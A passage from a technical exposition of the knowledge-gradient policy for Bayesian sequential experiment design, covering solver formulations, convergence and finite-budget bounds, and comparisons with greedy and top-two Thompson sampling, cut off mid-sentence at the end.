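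sum over j of w_j · x^j'(θ + t_j u).

With five points, the program chooses six designs together. For thirty features plus a baseline, this takes 180 yes-or-no decisions instead of a list of a billion factors.

Two parts of this expression are still awkward for a solver. One is x^j'Σx, which contains products of yes-or-no variables, each an entry of x^j times an entry of x. The program replaces each product with a new variable and adds linear constraints that make the new variable 1 when both entries are 1, and 0 otherwise. Five points and 31 coefficients give about 4,800 such variables.

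The other is the square root of 1 + x'Σx in the denominator of u. Because the baseline entry of x is always 1, adding 1 to the baseline's entry on the diagonal of Σ gives a matrix P for which x'Px = 1 + x'Σx. The square root is then the length of the vector P^(1/2)x, and solvers can handle limits on the length of a vector, known as second-order cone constraints. Han and colleagues prove that the rewritten problem is equivalent to the quantized one. They rewrite A-optimal design in a similar way, since finding the design that most reduces the coefficients' total variance also means searching over all combinations.

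A solver for such mixed-integer problems divides the designs into groups, computes an upper bound on the best value in each group, and discards any group whose bound is below a value it has already found. This often saves a lot of computation, but in the worst case the time still grows exponentially. The solver can also handle linear restrictions on the features, including those that would prevent the problem from being split by feature.

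Han and colleagues also give a version that avoids the yes-or-no search. They collect the products into matrices that must be positive semidefinite and have rank one, then drop the rank condition. This leaves a convex problem, called a semidefinite relaxation, which software can solve efficiently. The solution may contain fractions, such as 0.6 of a supporter card, so the charity still has to turn it into a real design. Han reports that the relaxed version still performs well and scales better to large problems.

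### What the five points miss

Each point is the mean of T within its range, so by Jensen's inequality the quantized factor is never higher than the exact one. With five points and 4 degrees of freedom, the three alternatives from the exact calculation have the following factors.

| Measured alternative | Exact factor | Five-point factor |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.341 | 0.311 |
| B | 0.264 | 0.253 |
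| C | 0.529 | 0.489 |

The five-point factors are 4 to 9 percent too low, but the ranking is the same.

Errors are larger when only a very surprising result would change the final choice. A breakpoint beyond the outermost point contributes nothing, because none of the five imagined results reaches it. With 4 degrees of freedom, the outermost point is at 3.41, so a breakpoint at 5 is valued at zero instead of 0.0069 per unit of slope change. Quantization therefore removes some of the extra value that the Student-t distribution gives to measurements that are unlikely to change the final choice.

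The problem gets worse as a campaign goes on. The outermost point moves in toward 1.72 as the degrees of freedom increase, while the breakpoints tend to move out because the slopes shrink. Once every breakpoint is beyond the outermost point, all factors are zero and the solver cannot rank the designs. Using ten points moves the outermost point out from 3.41 to 7.86 with 4 degrees of freedom, but only from 1.89 to 2.69 with 20. A program can check for a zero optimum and, if it finds one, compute exact factors for a sample of designs, on the logarithmic scale if necessary.

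### Many features, few of which matter

Having many coefficients causes a statistical problem as well as a computational one. With 1,000 features and 50 tests, a computer can easily store the covariance matrix, but each update spreads the prediction error over every feature in the tested design, and most of those features may be irrelevant.

In *The Knowledge Gradient Policy Using A Sparse Additive Belief Model*, Li, Liu and Powell (2014) assume that only a few features have any effect. They estimate the coefficients with a form of the Lasso, a regression method that penalizes the size of the coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. When a new observation arrives, an algorithm updates the previous fit instead of starting over. For each feature, the experimenter also keeps a Beta distribution over the probability that it belongs in the model. The policy therefore combines Bayesian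 beliefs with the Lasso, which is not a Bayesian method.

The same idea extends to features with curved effects. Each effect is then a smooth function built from short polynomial pieces called B-splines, which gives each feature several coefficients. The penalty applies to these coefficients as a group, so a feature enters or leaves the model as a whole.

In controlled experiments, Li and colleagues found that the policy identified the relevant features among hundreds of dummy features and outperformed the knowledge-gradient policy for an ordinary linear model. Most features in those experiments had no effect, which matches the policy's assumption of sparsity. If hundreds of features each had a small real effect, setting most of them to zero could discard much of the difference between alternatives. *A Lasso-based Sparse Knowledge Gradient Policy for Sequential Optimal Learning* (2016) develops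 the linear case for experimental science.

RNA molecules are a plausible case of real sparsity, because a large molecule has many sites but only some are accessible to other molecules. In *A knowledge gradient policy for sequencing experiments*, Li, Reyes and colleagues use the sparse policy to decide which region to target next. In each experiment, a fluorescent probe binds to the chosen region, and the brightness indicates how accessible the region is.

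### Features on a continuous scale

Temperature, pressure and dose can take any value in a range, so the number of alternatives is infinite. If the model is linear and each feature can vary independently between −1 and 1, this makes the calculation no harder. The best final choice sets each feature to 1 or −1, depending on the sign of its coefficient, and so contributes |θ_j|. The factor is

KG(x) = sum over features j with u_j ≠ 0 of 2|u_j| · f_s(|θ_j| / |u_j|),

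which is the binary formula with twice the slope change, because a change of sign moves the feature from one end of its range to the other.

Other shapes need a different formula. If the features must lie within a sphere of radius 1, the highest estimate is the length of the vector θ, and the factor is the average length of θ + uT minus the length of θ. There are no breakpoints, but the average is still over a single random number, so numerical integration can compute it.

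A straight-line model will often be wrong for temperature or dose, which may have a best value in the middle of the range. The experimenter can add squares of the features and keep the model linear in the coefficients, but then the best setting moves continuously as T changes. The experimenter could put a grid over the range and use the envelope method, but with 20 values per feature, three features give 8,000 grid points and six give 64 million.

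*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* describes a method that searches for the best measurement without a grid. The program simulates a result for a proposed measurement, finds the best final choice given that result, and calculates how a small shift in the measurement would change the estimate at that choice. It can hold the final choice fixed in this calculation because a small move away from an optimum has no first-order effect on the value. The program averages these calculations over many simulated results to find which direction to shift the measurement to increase its knowledge-gradient factor. The search can stop at a local peak, so the program runs it from several starting points and keeps the best measurement it finds.

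## What is proved about the policy and where one-step reasoning fails

With one measurement left, the knowledge-gradient policy is optimal by construction for any belief and any kind of noise, as long as the experimenter computes the knowledge-gradient factor exactly and takes expectations under the stated prior.

Wang and Powell (2016) point out in *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* that the policy is optimal for any budget when there are only two alternatives. With independent normal beliefs and known noise, each alternative has the same gap to its rival, so the policy measures the one with the steeper slope, whose measurement removes more variance from the difference between the two. How much variance a measurement removes doesn't depend on the results, and it shrinks each time the experimenter repeats the measurement. Taking the largest available reduction at each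 step therefore gives the largest total reduction after any number of steps, and the value of the measurements for choosing between two alternatives depends only on that total.

With three or more alternatives and more than one measurement, the guarantees are weaker.

### Finding the best alternative eventually

Frazier and colleagues prove that, under a correlated normal prior with known noise variances, the policy finds the best of finitely many alternatives as the budget grows without limit. Their proof shows that estimates and covariances converge under any policy, because each new estimate equals the old one on average and the variances are bounded. If the experimenter keeps measuring an alternative, its factor shrinks to zero because there is less and less to learn from it.

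Suppose that some alternative kept a positive factor in the limit. The experimenter must have measured it only finitely often. But its factor would eventually exceed all those that are shrinking to zero, and the policy would select it again, which is a contradiction. So every factor goes to zero. With normal noise, a factor is zero only if all the slopes are equal, and if that holds whichever alternative one measures, every pair of alternatives has the same covariance. Any remaining uncertainty is then about a shift common to all the true values, which doesn't affect which alternative is best.

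The last step needs all the factors to be zero. A single zero factor does not necessarily mean that the alternative is perfectly known, although the supplement suggests this. In the Red Cross example, the plain letter had a factor of exactly zero before the first test, even though its success rate was uncertain.

The argument also depends on noise that can push an observation any distance from its predicted value. In the earlier medical example, where a trial can only succeed or fail, the factors of treatments A and B are both zero. A doctor who breaks ties in favor of A never tries B, however large the budget, even though B may be the better treatment.

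Convergence is a modest guarantee, because measuring every alternative in rotation also finds the best one eventually. Frazier and colleagues treat it as a requirement for using a policy, with no bearing on how well the policy does with a finite budget. They add that the knowledge-gradient policy is the only stationary policy (one that applies the same rule at every step) that is optimal both for one measurement and in the limit, apart from how it breaks ties. But any stationary policy that is optimal for one measurement must always select the largest factor, so uniqueness follows from that condition alone, and the rest of the claim is that the policy converges.

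### Convergence when the noise is unknown

For regression with a normal-gamma belief, Han and colleagues prove that the coefficients themselves converge. They assume that the set of alternatives is finite, that the alternatives' feature vectors span the coefficient space, and that the belief starts with more than one degree of freedom, so that the factor is finite.

The first step is to show that the estimated noise precision a/b converges to the true ρ under any policy. Because there are finitely many alternatives, any policy must measure at least one of them infinitely often, and the sample variance of those measurements converges to the true noise variance.

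Next, consider an alternative x that the experimenter has measured n times. Its relative variance satisfies

x'Σx ≤ 1/n,

because n measurements of x alone would bring it at least that low, and other measurements can only reduce it further. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the covariance of x with any other alternative w:

(w'Σx)² ≤ (w'Σ⁰w)(x'Σx),

where Σ⁰ is the initial matrix. So when n goes to infinity, every slope for a measurement of x goes to zero, and so does the factor of x. The same contradiction as before shows that the factors of all the alternatives go to zero.

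At this point the slopes for each measurement have become equal, but they could still be positive. The proof rules this out using the symmetry of Σ. If w'Σx approaches the same number for every w, and x'Σw approaches the same number for every x, then all these numbers are equal. One of the alternatives has been measured infinitely often, so its variance approaches zero, and the shared number must be zero. Every variance x'Σx therefore approaches zero, and since the features span the space, so does Σ.

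Han and colleagues cite a classical theorem on least squares to conclude that the estimates θ converge to the true β. That theorem covers designs fixed in advance, but here the design depends on earlier results. The conclusion still holds without the theorem, because when the posterior variance goes to zero, the posterior mean converges to the true value for almost every β that the prior could produce.

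For the Red Cross, the policy will therefore eventually learn the baseline, the card effect and the story effect, even though learning the baseline alone never helps the choice. The theorem doesn't give the number of mailings this takes. It also assumes that the linear model is correct, and it applies only to the exact factor. Under the five-point approximation, zero factors don't imply equal slopes, so a program that relies on the approximation alone could get stuck.

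### A bound for budgets in between

For a finite budget, Frazier and colleagues bound the loss from using the policy instead of an optimal one. Let D_k be the largest difference between two slopes that any single measurement could produce after k measurements. With N measurements in total,

loss ≤ (1/√(2π)) × max over measurement sequences of (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_{N−1}).

1/√(2π) is about 0.399, the same f(0) that appears in the factor for two tied alternatives. A measurement is most valuable when all estimates are tied, and its factor is then 0.399 times the difference between the highest and lowest slopes, so no single measurement can add more than 0.399 D_k. The policy's expected gain is at least that of the best single measurement, because it makes that measurement first and later ones do no harm on average. Any loss relative to the optimum must therefore come from the other N − 1 measurements.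 When N = 1, the sum is empty and the loss is zero.

The bound loosens quickly because it includes no gain for the policy after its first measurement, but the maximum gain for the optimal policy at every measurement. Suppose there are 100 alternatives with independent standard normal priors and a noise variance of 1. As long as at least one alternative is unmeasured, D_k is 0.707, so each extra measurement adds 0.28 to the bound. Learning all 100 values perfectly would be worth only 2.51. With ten or more measurements, the bound exceeds that and so rules nothing out.

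### Sixty-three percent, under a condition

Wang and Powell looked for a bound that stays useful as the budget grows, and took one from the theory of submodular functions. These functions have diminishing returns, meaning that an item adds less to a larger collection than to a smaller one. If one builds a collection by always adding the item with the largest immediate gain, a classical theorem guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible value.

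Wang and Powell prove that, under every independent normal prior with noisy measurements, an alternative's factor can rise as results come in, so diminishing returns do not hold in the strictest sense. In the earlier three-alternative example, one disappointing result for alternative 3 raised the factor of alternative 1 from 0.335 to 0.98.

They therefore average over results. Let v(Z) be the expected gain from an allocation Z, a list of how many times to measure each alternative, when the experimenter fixes the list in advance. If v has diminishing returns, they show that

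F(knowledge gradient) / F(best) ≥ 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N,

which is 75 percent for two measurements and falls toward 63 percent. The quantity F, which they call the prior-value, is the average of v(Z) over the allocations that a policy might produce.

F differs from the expected gain from using the policy because it ignores the benefit of reacting to results. A second measurement of an alternative is worth more when it is made only after a promising result than when it is planned from the start, but F values both the same. Since F is an average of v(Z), no policy can have a higher F than the best fixed list. The theorem therefore compares the policy with a plan made in advance, without counting that benefit.

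The condition is also hard to establish. Wang and Powell prove it for two independent alternatives with equal initial estimates, where the policy is already optimal. With unequal estimates, they find that returns from measuring the two alternatives can increase at first and diminish only once the measurements are precise enough. There is no simple formula for more alternatives or correlated beliefs, and they suggest checking the condition by simulation.

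### How the policy divides its measurements in the long run

Li and Gao (2022), in *On the Finite-Time Performance of the Knowledge Gradient Algorithm*, object that nobody can verify this condition in general or compute the optimum in the ratio. They bound the probability of a wrong final choice and the expected opportunity cost directly. They assume fixed true values with a unique best, independent alternatives, known noise variances, and an uninformative prior.

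Under these assumptions, both quantities fall exponentially with the number of measurements. But the bounds that show this hold only after some random time T that no one can compute. To avoid relying on T, Li and Gao add an initial stage in which the experimenter measures every alternative n₀ times. Their upper bounds then hold for any budget, but they use only the measurements that this stage guarantees, so they keep falling only if n₀ grows with the budget.

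One of their test problems shows how conservative this bound is. Nine alternatives are worth 1, the tenth is worth 2, and the noise standard deviation is 1. With five initial measurements of each alternative, the bound on the error probability is 1.9, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The bound falls below 5 percent only with 28 initial measurements of each alternative, or 280 in total. After that many measurements, choosing the alternative with the highest average would be wrong less than 0.1 percent of the time.

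The more informative result concerns the allocation. Write gap_i for the distance between the true value of alternative i and that of the best, and for the best alternative itself use its lead over the runner-up. Let σ_i be the standard deviation of the noise. In the long run, the number of measurements of i is proportional to

σ_i / gap_i.

Li and Gao's bounds imply these limiting proportions, which earlier work had established. The proportions also follow from the formula for independent beliefs. After n_i measurements, the slope of alternative i is about σ_i/n_i, so its factor is roughly exp(−½(gap_i n_i/σ_i)²). The policy always measures the alternative with the largest factor, which keeps the factors nearly equal, and they are equal when gap_i n_i/σ_i is the same for all alternatives.

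These proportions give too many measurements to clearly inferior alternatives. Suppose the best of 100 alternatives leads one rival by 1 and the other 98 by 5, with a noise standard deviation of 1. Each of the 98 is five times as far behind as the close rival and gets a fifth as many measurements, but together they take 91 percent. The best alternative and its close rival get less than 5 percent each, and the probability of confusing them falls roughly as exp(−0.012n) after n measurements. With the best fixed proportions, these two get about half of all measurements and the error probability falls as exp(−0.0625n). The policy would need more than five times as many measurements to reach the same error probability.

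Yang, Gao and Ho (2023), in *Improving the Knowledge Gradient Algorithm*, prove that the policy is not asymptotically optimal in this sense. Their improved version still looks one step ahead but chooses the measurement that most increases the probability of selecting the best alternative at the end. They prove that this rule is asymptotically optimal and extend it to finding every alternative within some tolerance of the best and to finding those that meet a set of constraints.

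The new criterion has a drawback when budgets are small, because it ignores how far a choice falls short of the best. A chemist who picks a compound 0.01 below the best has done well by opportunity cost, but by the new criterion has failed as badly as one who picks a compound 10 below. The long-run comparison also concerns budgets large enough that errors are already rare, and 50 tests of 100,000 compounds are too few for that. Neither the bounds nor the proportions cover a linear model, where measuring one alternative also gives information about others. Li and Gao expect that even unknown variances would make their analysis very difficult.

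### When one measurement is worth almost nothing

The policy's main weakness appears when a single measurement is too noisy to change the final choice but many together could. Suppose one alternative is known to be worth 0. Another has an estimate of −1, a prior standard deviation of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 10.

Taking n measurements and averaging them is equivalent to one measurement with a noise variance of 100/n. The slope for the whole batch is therefore

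s = √(n/(100 + n)),

and the batch is worth s f(−1/s), by the formula for independent normal beliefs.

| Measurements n | Slope of the batch | Value of the batch | Value per measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 4 × 10⁻²⁶ | 4 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| 10 | 0.302 | 0.000036 | 0.0000036 |
| 50 | 0.577 | 0.0098 | 0.00020 |
| 100 | 0.707 | 0.025 | 0.00025 |
| 200 | 0.816 | 0.044 | 0.00022 |
| 1,000 | 0.953 | 0.072 | 0.00007 |

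One result would have to be ten standard deviations above its expected value to change the choice. The average of 100 results needs to be only 1.4 standard deviations above. Plotted against n, the value of the batch forms an S: each measurement adds more than the one before until n = 50, and less afterward. The curve levels off at 0.083, the value of knowing the alternative perfectly. (With unknown noise and 4 degrees of freedom, the heavier tails would make the first measurement worth about 0.0001.)

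Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, traces this effect in economics to Radner and Stiglitz (1984) and shows that whether returns diminish depends on how one measures the amount of information. An experimenter pays for measurements, so the relevant scale here is the number of measurements, n.

The S-shape does no harm in the example when measurements are free. The known alternative has a factor of zero, so the policy measures the unknown one every time, as it should with two alternatives. But if each measurement costs 0.0001, 100 of them cost 0.01 and are worth 0.025, yet an experimenter who measures only when the factor exceeds the cost of one measurement will never start.

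The policy can also choose an alternative that is worth more for one measurement but less for many. If we add a third alternative with an estimate of 0, a prior standard deviation of 0.05 and the same noise, one measurement of it is worth 0.0001, so the policy starts there. A hundred measurements of it would be worth only 0.001, a twenty-fifth of the value of a hundred measurements of the alternative at −1.

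*Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* (Frazier and Powell, 2010) shows that, because of the same effect, when alternatives have identical priors it is often better to ignore an arbitrary subset of them completely than to divide the budget equally among all. For example, suppose there are 100 alternatives with independent standard normal priors, a noise standard deviation of 10 and a budget of 100 measurements. Measuring each alternative once raises the expected value of the final choice by 0.25. Measuring ten alternatives ten times each raises it by 0.46, and measuring five twenty times each raises it by 0.48. Measuring only two, fifty times each, raises it by 0.39.

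### Looking ahead over a batch

Frazier and Powell prove that returns do diminish once every alternative has had enough measurements, and they propose a policy for the stage before that. *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient*, a reading list on Powell's website, calls it KG(*). For each alternative x, the experimenter computes the value of n repeated measurements, KG_n(x), and finds the batch size with the highest average:

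max over n of KG_n(x) / n.

The experimenter then measures the alternative with the largest such average, updates the belief and repeats the calculation. The experimenter doesn't have to finish the batch, so a few bad results can end it early. If returns diminish from the start, the best batch size is 1 and the rule is the ordinary knowledge-gradient policy.

In the example with three alternatives, the unknown alternative at −1 has its highest average, 0.00025, at about 104 measurements, while the third alternative has its highest, 0.0001, at one measurement. KG(*) therefore measures the alternative at −1 first, unlike the ordinary policy. According to the reading list, KG(*) works well when the S-shape is pronounced.

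The calculation carries over to the linear model with unknown noise. A batch of n measurements of x moves the estimate of alternative w with slope

w'Σx · √(b / (a(1/n + x'Σx))),

which is the earlier formula with 1/n in place of 1. The standardized surprise in the batch average still has 2a degrees of freedom, so the experimenter can use the same envelope method for each batch size.

The average ignores how many measurements are left. With 20 left, the alternative at −1 can return only 0.00005 per measurement, and the third alternative is the better start. An experimenter can fix this by considering only batches that fit the remaining budget. A harder problem is that alternatives may reach their highest averages at very different batch sizes. If the third alternative had a prior standard deviation of 0.1, its first measurement would be worth 0.0004, and KG(*) would start with it. But 100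 measurements of it would be worth 0.004, while 100 of the alternative at −1 would be worth 0.025.

Calculating the value of repeating one measurement also doesn't show what different measurements achieve together. The plain Red Cross letter has a value of zero for any batch size, but testing it once makes a later test of the combined letter more informative about the card and the story. If the noise estimate stays the same, the slope of each effect in that later test rises from 0.150 to 0.160.

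### When looking one step ahead is exactly right

Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis (2017), in *Optimal Learning from Multiple Information Sources*, found a class of problems where planning ahead has no benefit, even though the measurements make one another more useful. In their introductory example, a decision-maker wants to predict an unknown θ, which here is a single number rather than the vector of estimated coefficients. One source measures θ plus an unknown constant bias, and another measures the bias alone. Both measurements contain normal noise, and θ and the bias have independent standard normal priors.

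The second source, which reports on the bias, is useless by itself, much like the plain letter. Suppose its noise variance is 1 and the biased source's is 4. A decision-maker who always chooses the report that most reduces the current uncertainty about θ consults the biased source three times and then the source on the bias once. After that, they take two biased reports for each report on the bias. Liang and colleagues prove that this sequence is optimal at every length, meaning that no other set of the same number of reports would have been better.

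The proof uses an exchange argument. With normal reports, the variance of θ depends only on how many reports of each kind have been taken, not on their order or contents. Suppose someone departs from the one-step rule by taking a report on the bias too early, which postpones a biased report, and then returns to the rule. By the time the rule itself would have turned to the source on the bias, both sequences contain the same reports. The early report therefore brings no later advantage, and until that point the variance is higher than it would have been under the rule.

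The result extends to several sources and several unknown quantities, of which only one affects the payoff. It applies to any decision that depends on that quantity, even if the decision-maker doesn't know when the decision will come. It requires conditions on how the sources relate to one another, and Liang and colleagues give an example that violates them. Two sources report 3θ + b and 5θ + 2b, where θ is the quantity that affects the payoff, b is the bias, and all variances are 1. One report from the second source reduces the variance of θ to 0.167, compared with 0.182 for the first, so the one-step rule starts with the second. The best next report is then from the first source and reduces the variance to 0.146, but two reports from the first source would have reduced it to 0.143.

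Such losses don't last. In the general model, the one-step rule and the optimum eventually differ by at most one in the number of reports they take from each source. *Optimal and Myopic Information Acquisition* (Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis, 2017) adds that the one-step rule is optimal if the decision-maker can take enough samples in each period. When information arrives continuously, *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis, 2022) gives conditions on the prior that allow an exact description of the optimal strategy.

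The crucial assumption is that only one unknown quantity matters. We can then rank all possible sets of reports by the variance of that quantity, and a lower variance is better for every decision. A choice between two alternatives meets this assumption because it depends only on the difference between their values. The S-shape was harmless with one known and one unknown alternative for the same reason. The first measurement was worth almost nothing, but the policy only had to rank the measurements correctly.

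With three alternatives there are two independent differences, so the measurements can't be ranked by a single variance. Which difference is more valuable to learn about depends on the current estimates and on how many measurements remain. It also changes as results come in. If alternative A does badly, the comparison between B and C matters most. Liang and colleagues only partially extend their result to payoffs that depend on several unknown quantities, and a chemist choosing among 100,000 compounds with 51 unknown coefficients is well outside the case they solve.

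## Comparison with greedy and Thompson sampling when only the final choice counts

An experimenter using the knowledge-gradient policy may measure an alternative that has almost no chance of being the final choice. An experimenter using the greedy rule never does this, and one using Thompson sampling does it only as often as a random draw from the posterior ranks that alternative first.

In the example with A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, 1), the estimates are 1.0, 0.8 and −0.2, so a greedy experimenter measures A. A Thompson sampler draws the two coefficients and measures C only if it beats both A and B. C beats B only when the first coefficient is negative, which has a probability of 19 percent, and requiring C to beat A as well lowers the probability to 17 percent. Yet C has the largest knowledge-gradient factor, because its value equals B's value minus A's.

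The table shows how often each policy measures each alternative first, and the expected gain if that is the only measurement.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.341 |
| Thompson sampling | 54% | 29% | 17% | 0.351 |
| Random | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.378 |
| Knowledge gradient | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.529 |

Thompson sampling gains hardly more than the greedy rule and less than random measurement, which at least selects C a third of the time.

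The earlier factory example is more extreme. The present process has a known profit of 10, one unit of an additive is expected to give 9, and three units would lose money but reveal the most about the additive. The greedy policy measures the present process forever and learns nothing. Thompson sampling measures the present process 69 percent of the time, tries one unit 31 percent of the time and almost never tries three. The expected gain from the first measurement is 0 for the greedy policy, 0.06 for Thompson sampling and 0.36 for the knowledge-gradient policy.

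Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling*, also credit the knowledge gradient with valuing this kind of indirect information.

These figures all assume a single measurement and a correct belief, conditions under which the knowledge-gradient policy is optimal by definition. Over a full series of measurements, the greedy rule and Thompson sampling have different problems.

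### How the greedy rule settles on the wrong alternative

Suppose that in the three-alternative example A is truly worth 1 and B is truly worth 2, with a noise standard deviation of 1. The greedy experimenter starts with A. Measuring A reveals nothing about B, whose estimate stays at 0.8, so the experimenter continues with A for as long as its estimate is above 0.8. After n measurements, the estimate of A is

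1 + (sum of the n noise terms) / (n + 1).

Under the greedy rule, the estimate for A never falls below 0.8 in about 30 percent of campaigns. In those campaigns the experimenter never tries B, which is better, and the opportunity cost is 1 however large the budget. In the other 70 percent, the experimenter tries B only after an unlucky run of results for A.

When alternatives share more coefficients, each measurement changes more estimates, but the experimenter can still get stuck. In the Red Cross example, the charity's estimates are −2.9 for the baseline, 0.1 for the supporter card and 0.2 for the preparedness story. If the true values were −2.7, −0.3 and 0.5, the card would put donors off. The letter with both features would have a true logit of −2.5, a success rate of 7.6 percent, while the letter with only the story would have a logit of −2.2 and a rate of 10.0 percent.

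The greedy rule starts with the combined letter, which does slightly better than expected. The update raises the estimates of all three coefficients by the same amount. If the charity keeps testing this letter, the estimates approach −2.87, 0.13 and 0.23. The charity then knows the success rate of the combined letter very accurately and still believes that the card helps. With a noise standard deviation of 0.3, this happens in more than nine campaigns out of ten.

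The knowledge-gradient policy also starts with the combined letter. If the result is exactly as expected, repeating the test has a factor of 0.0027 logits, while testing either the card or the story alone has a factor of 0.017, about six times as much. The charity therefore tests one of the features separately, which it needs to do to find out that the card is harmful.

Thompson sampling also avoids this problem. If the charity can combine the features freely, the best letter under a draw includes every feature with a positive drawn coefficient. At the start, a Thompson sampler therefore includes the card with probability 62 percent and the story with probability 73 percent. The letters vary from test to test, so the charity can separate the effects. Thompson sampling has a different problem, which appears later in the campaign.

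### Why Thompson sampling slows down

Once one alternative has a 95 percent chance of being the best, Thompson sampling measures it 19 times out of 20. This makes sense when the reward from every measurement counts. But when only the final choice counts, most of those measurements are wasted, because the remaining uncertainty is about the other alternatives.

A rough calculation shows how serious this becomes. Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, the leader's value is already well known, and a rival is truly worse by a certain gap. After n_i measurements of the rival, the probability that it is the best is roughly

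exp(−½ (gap/σ)² n_i).

Thompson sampling measures the rival next with a probability equal to the probability that the rival is the best. The wait for the next measurement of the rival is therefore about exp(½ (gap/σ)² n_i) rounds, where n_i is the number of times the rival has been measured, so each measurement makes the next wait longer. The number of these measurements grows only with the logarithm of the budget. If the gap equals σ, a budget ten times larger adds only four or five measurements of the rival. The probability that the rival is the best falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the total number of measurements.

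If the experimenter instead divided the measurements equally between the two, as the knowledge-gradient policy does here, this probability would fall roughly as exp(−n/8).

With more alternatives, the knowledge-gradient policy still measures the weaker ones much more often than a Thompson sampler. For k independent alternatives with known noise, *On the Finite-Time Performance of the Knowledge Gradient Algorithm* proves that once the total number of measurements n passes some random time, every alternative has been measured at least (n/k)^(3/4) times. With ten alternatives and 10,000 measurements, that is at least about 180 each, if the random time has passed.

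*Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification* (Russo, 2016) proves that, for fixed true values, the probability that the belief assigns to a wrong alternative being the best falls only polynomially in the number of measurements under Thompson sampling. Under the best possible policies, it falls exponentially. Russo also cites a 2009 result by Bubeck and colleagues, which shows that any policy with a very low total loss during measurement must be far from optimal for selecting the best alternative. Thompson sampling therefore converges slowly partly because it earns rewards efficiently.

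To measure the size of the effect, Russo compared standard Thompson sampling with a modified version that divides its measurements more evenly. The test used five alternatives that succeed with probabilities of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent. Each policy started with independent uniform priors and continued until some alternative had a given probability of being the best. Averaged over 100 runs, standard Thompson sampling reached low levels of confidence as quickly as the modified version, but it needed over 60 percent more measurements to reach 95 percent confidence and over 250 percent more to reach 99 percent. Russo left out the 99.9 percent level because standard Thompson sampling took too long to reach it.

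The experiment measures the time needed to become confident, not the opportunity cost after a fixed budget. An experimenter can make the right choice with only 80 percent confidence, and a wrong choice between two nearly equal alternatives loses little value. A chemist with 50 tests and 100,000 compounds will probably never be 95 percent sure of having found the best one. For that chemist, the tie at low confidence is at least as relevant as the large difference at 99 percent.

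### The top-two repair

Russo's modified version is called top-two Thompson sampling. Each measurement takes three steps:

1. Draw from the current belief and find the best alternative under the draw. Call it the leader.
2. Toss a coin. With probability ½ (or another chosen probability), measure the leader.
3. Otherwise, keep drawing until a different alternative comes out best, and measure that one, the challenger.

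Under top-two Thompson sampling, an experimenter who is nearly certain which alternative is best still measures the others half of the time, choosing among them in proportion to their probabilities of being the best. If one of them has had too few measurements, its probability is higher than the rest, so the experimenter measures it more often until the evidence against each is about equal. In Russo's five-alternative experiment, about half of the measurements went to the best alternative and most of the rest to the second best, the hardest to distinguish from it. Top-two Thompson sampling needed fewer than half as many measurements as dividing them equally among all five.

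Russo proves that with the best coin, no policy can make the error probability fall at a faster exponential rate. The best coin depends on the unknown true values, but a fair coin always achieves at least half the best rate, so in the long run it needs at most twice as many measurements as the best coin. The same guarantees hold for two variants without the random draws. One finds the two alternatives with the highest probabilities of being the best. The other also considers how much better each alternative is expected to be when it is the best.

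*Improving the Expected Improvement Algorithm* (Qin, Klabjan and Russo, 2017) applies the repair to expected improvement, which can also perform very poorly at selecting the best alternative. The challenger is the alternative with the largest expected improvement over the leader, taking into account the uncertainty about both. The greedy rule can also benefit from a challenger. *Top Two Algorithms Revisited* (Jourdan, Degenne and colleagues, 2022) shows that the leader can be the alternative with the highest average so far, without the random draw. It also extends the guarantees from normal measurements with known variances to measurements that stay within fixed limits.

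Top-two Thompson sampling is also easy to combine with a normal-gamma belief. The experimenter draws the noise precision, then the coefficients given that precision. *Bayesian Best-Arm Identification for Selecting Influenza Mitigation Strategies* (2017) uses a version with Student-t beliefs about separate alternatives. It starts by measuring every alternative twice, because the beliefs are not proper distributions until then, and this would take 200,000 tests for 100,000 compounds. Under the linear model, a proper normal-gamma prior avoids these initial measurements, because all compounds share the coefficients and the noise precision.

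Late in a campaign, finding a challenger can take many draws. If the leader has a 99 percent chance of being the best, a different alternative appears only about once in 100 draws. The extra draws add little time when each takes a computer a fraction of a millisecond and a test takes a day.

### The knowledge gradient against the repaired rule

For independent alternatives and very large budgets, top-two Thompson sampling does better than the knowledge-gradient policy. Russo remarks that the knowledge-gradient policy's long-run proportions could be very far from optimal, and they are in the earlier example with one close rival and 98 distant ones, where its error probability falls roughly as exp(−0.012n). With a fair coin, top-two Thompson sampling gives half of the measurements to the best alternative and divides the rest so that the evidence against every rival is equal. By Russo's formula,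 its error probability falls as exp(−0.048n), so it needs only about a quarter as many measurements. Yang and colleagues designed an improved knowledge-gradient policy to remove this disadvantage, and they report that it also performed better in numerical examples.

Long-run rates are a poor guide to smaller budgets, however, as Russo's own simulations show. They cover fourteen problems with 5 to 15 independent alternatives, each run 400 times. Russo gave two competing policies the true values in advance, so that they could follow the long-run optimal proportions (or a standard approximation to them) from the first measurement. On every problem, both still needed at least 19 percent more measurements to reach 99 percent confidence than top-two Thompson sampling with a fair coin. In its worst case, one needed more than twice as many and the other more than three times as many. One explanation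 Russo suggests is that fixed proportions don't respond to unusual early results. If a policy with perfect long-run proportions can need so many more measurements, a policy with poor ones might still do well over 50 measurements. The simulations don't include the knowledge-gradient policy, so they don't show whether it does.

The linear model changes the comparison more, because top-two Thompson sampling still measures only alternatives that might be the best. For the first measurement in the three-alternative example, it selects A 44 percent of the time, B 34 percent and C 22 percent. The expected gain is 0.356, barely more than the 0.351 of ordinary Thompson sampling and far below the 0.529 of the knowledge-gradient policy. In the factory example, it divides its measurements equally between the present process, whose profit is already known, and the one-unit process. The expected gain from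 the first measurement is 0.10, compared with 0.36 for the knowledge-gradient policy.

This disadvantage can last for a whole campaign. Suppose A and B are truly worth 1.0 and 0.8, and the experimenter has learned enough to rule out C as the final choice. The top-two rule then alternates between A and B, more or less. After n measurements, the estimated difference between them has a variance of

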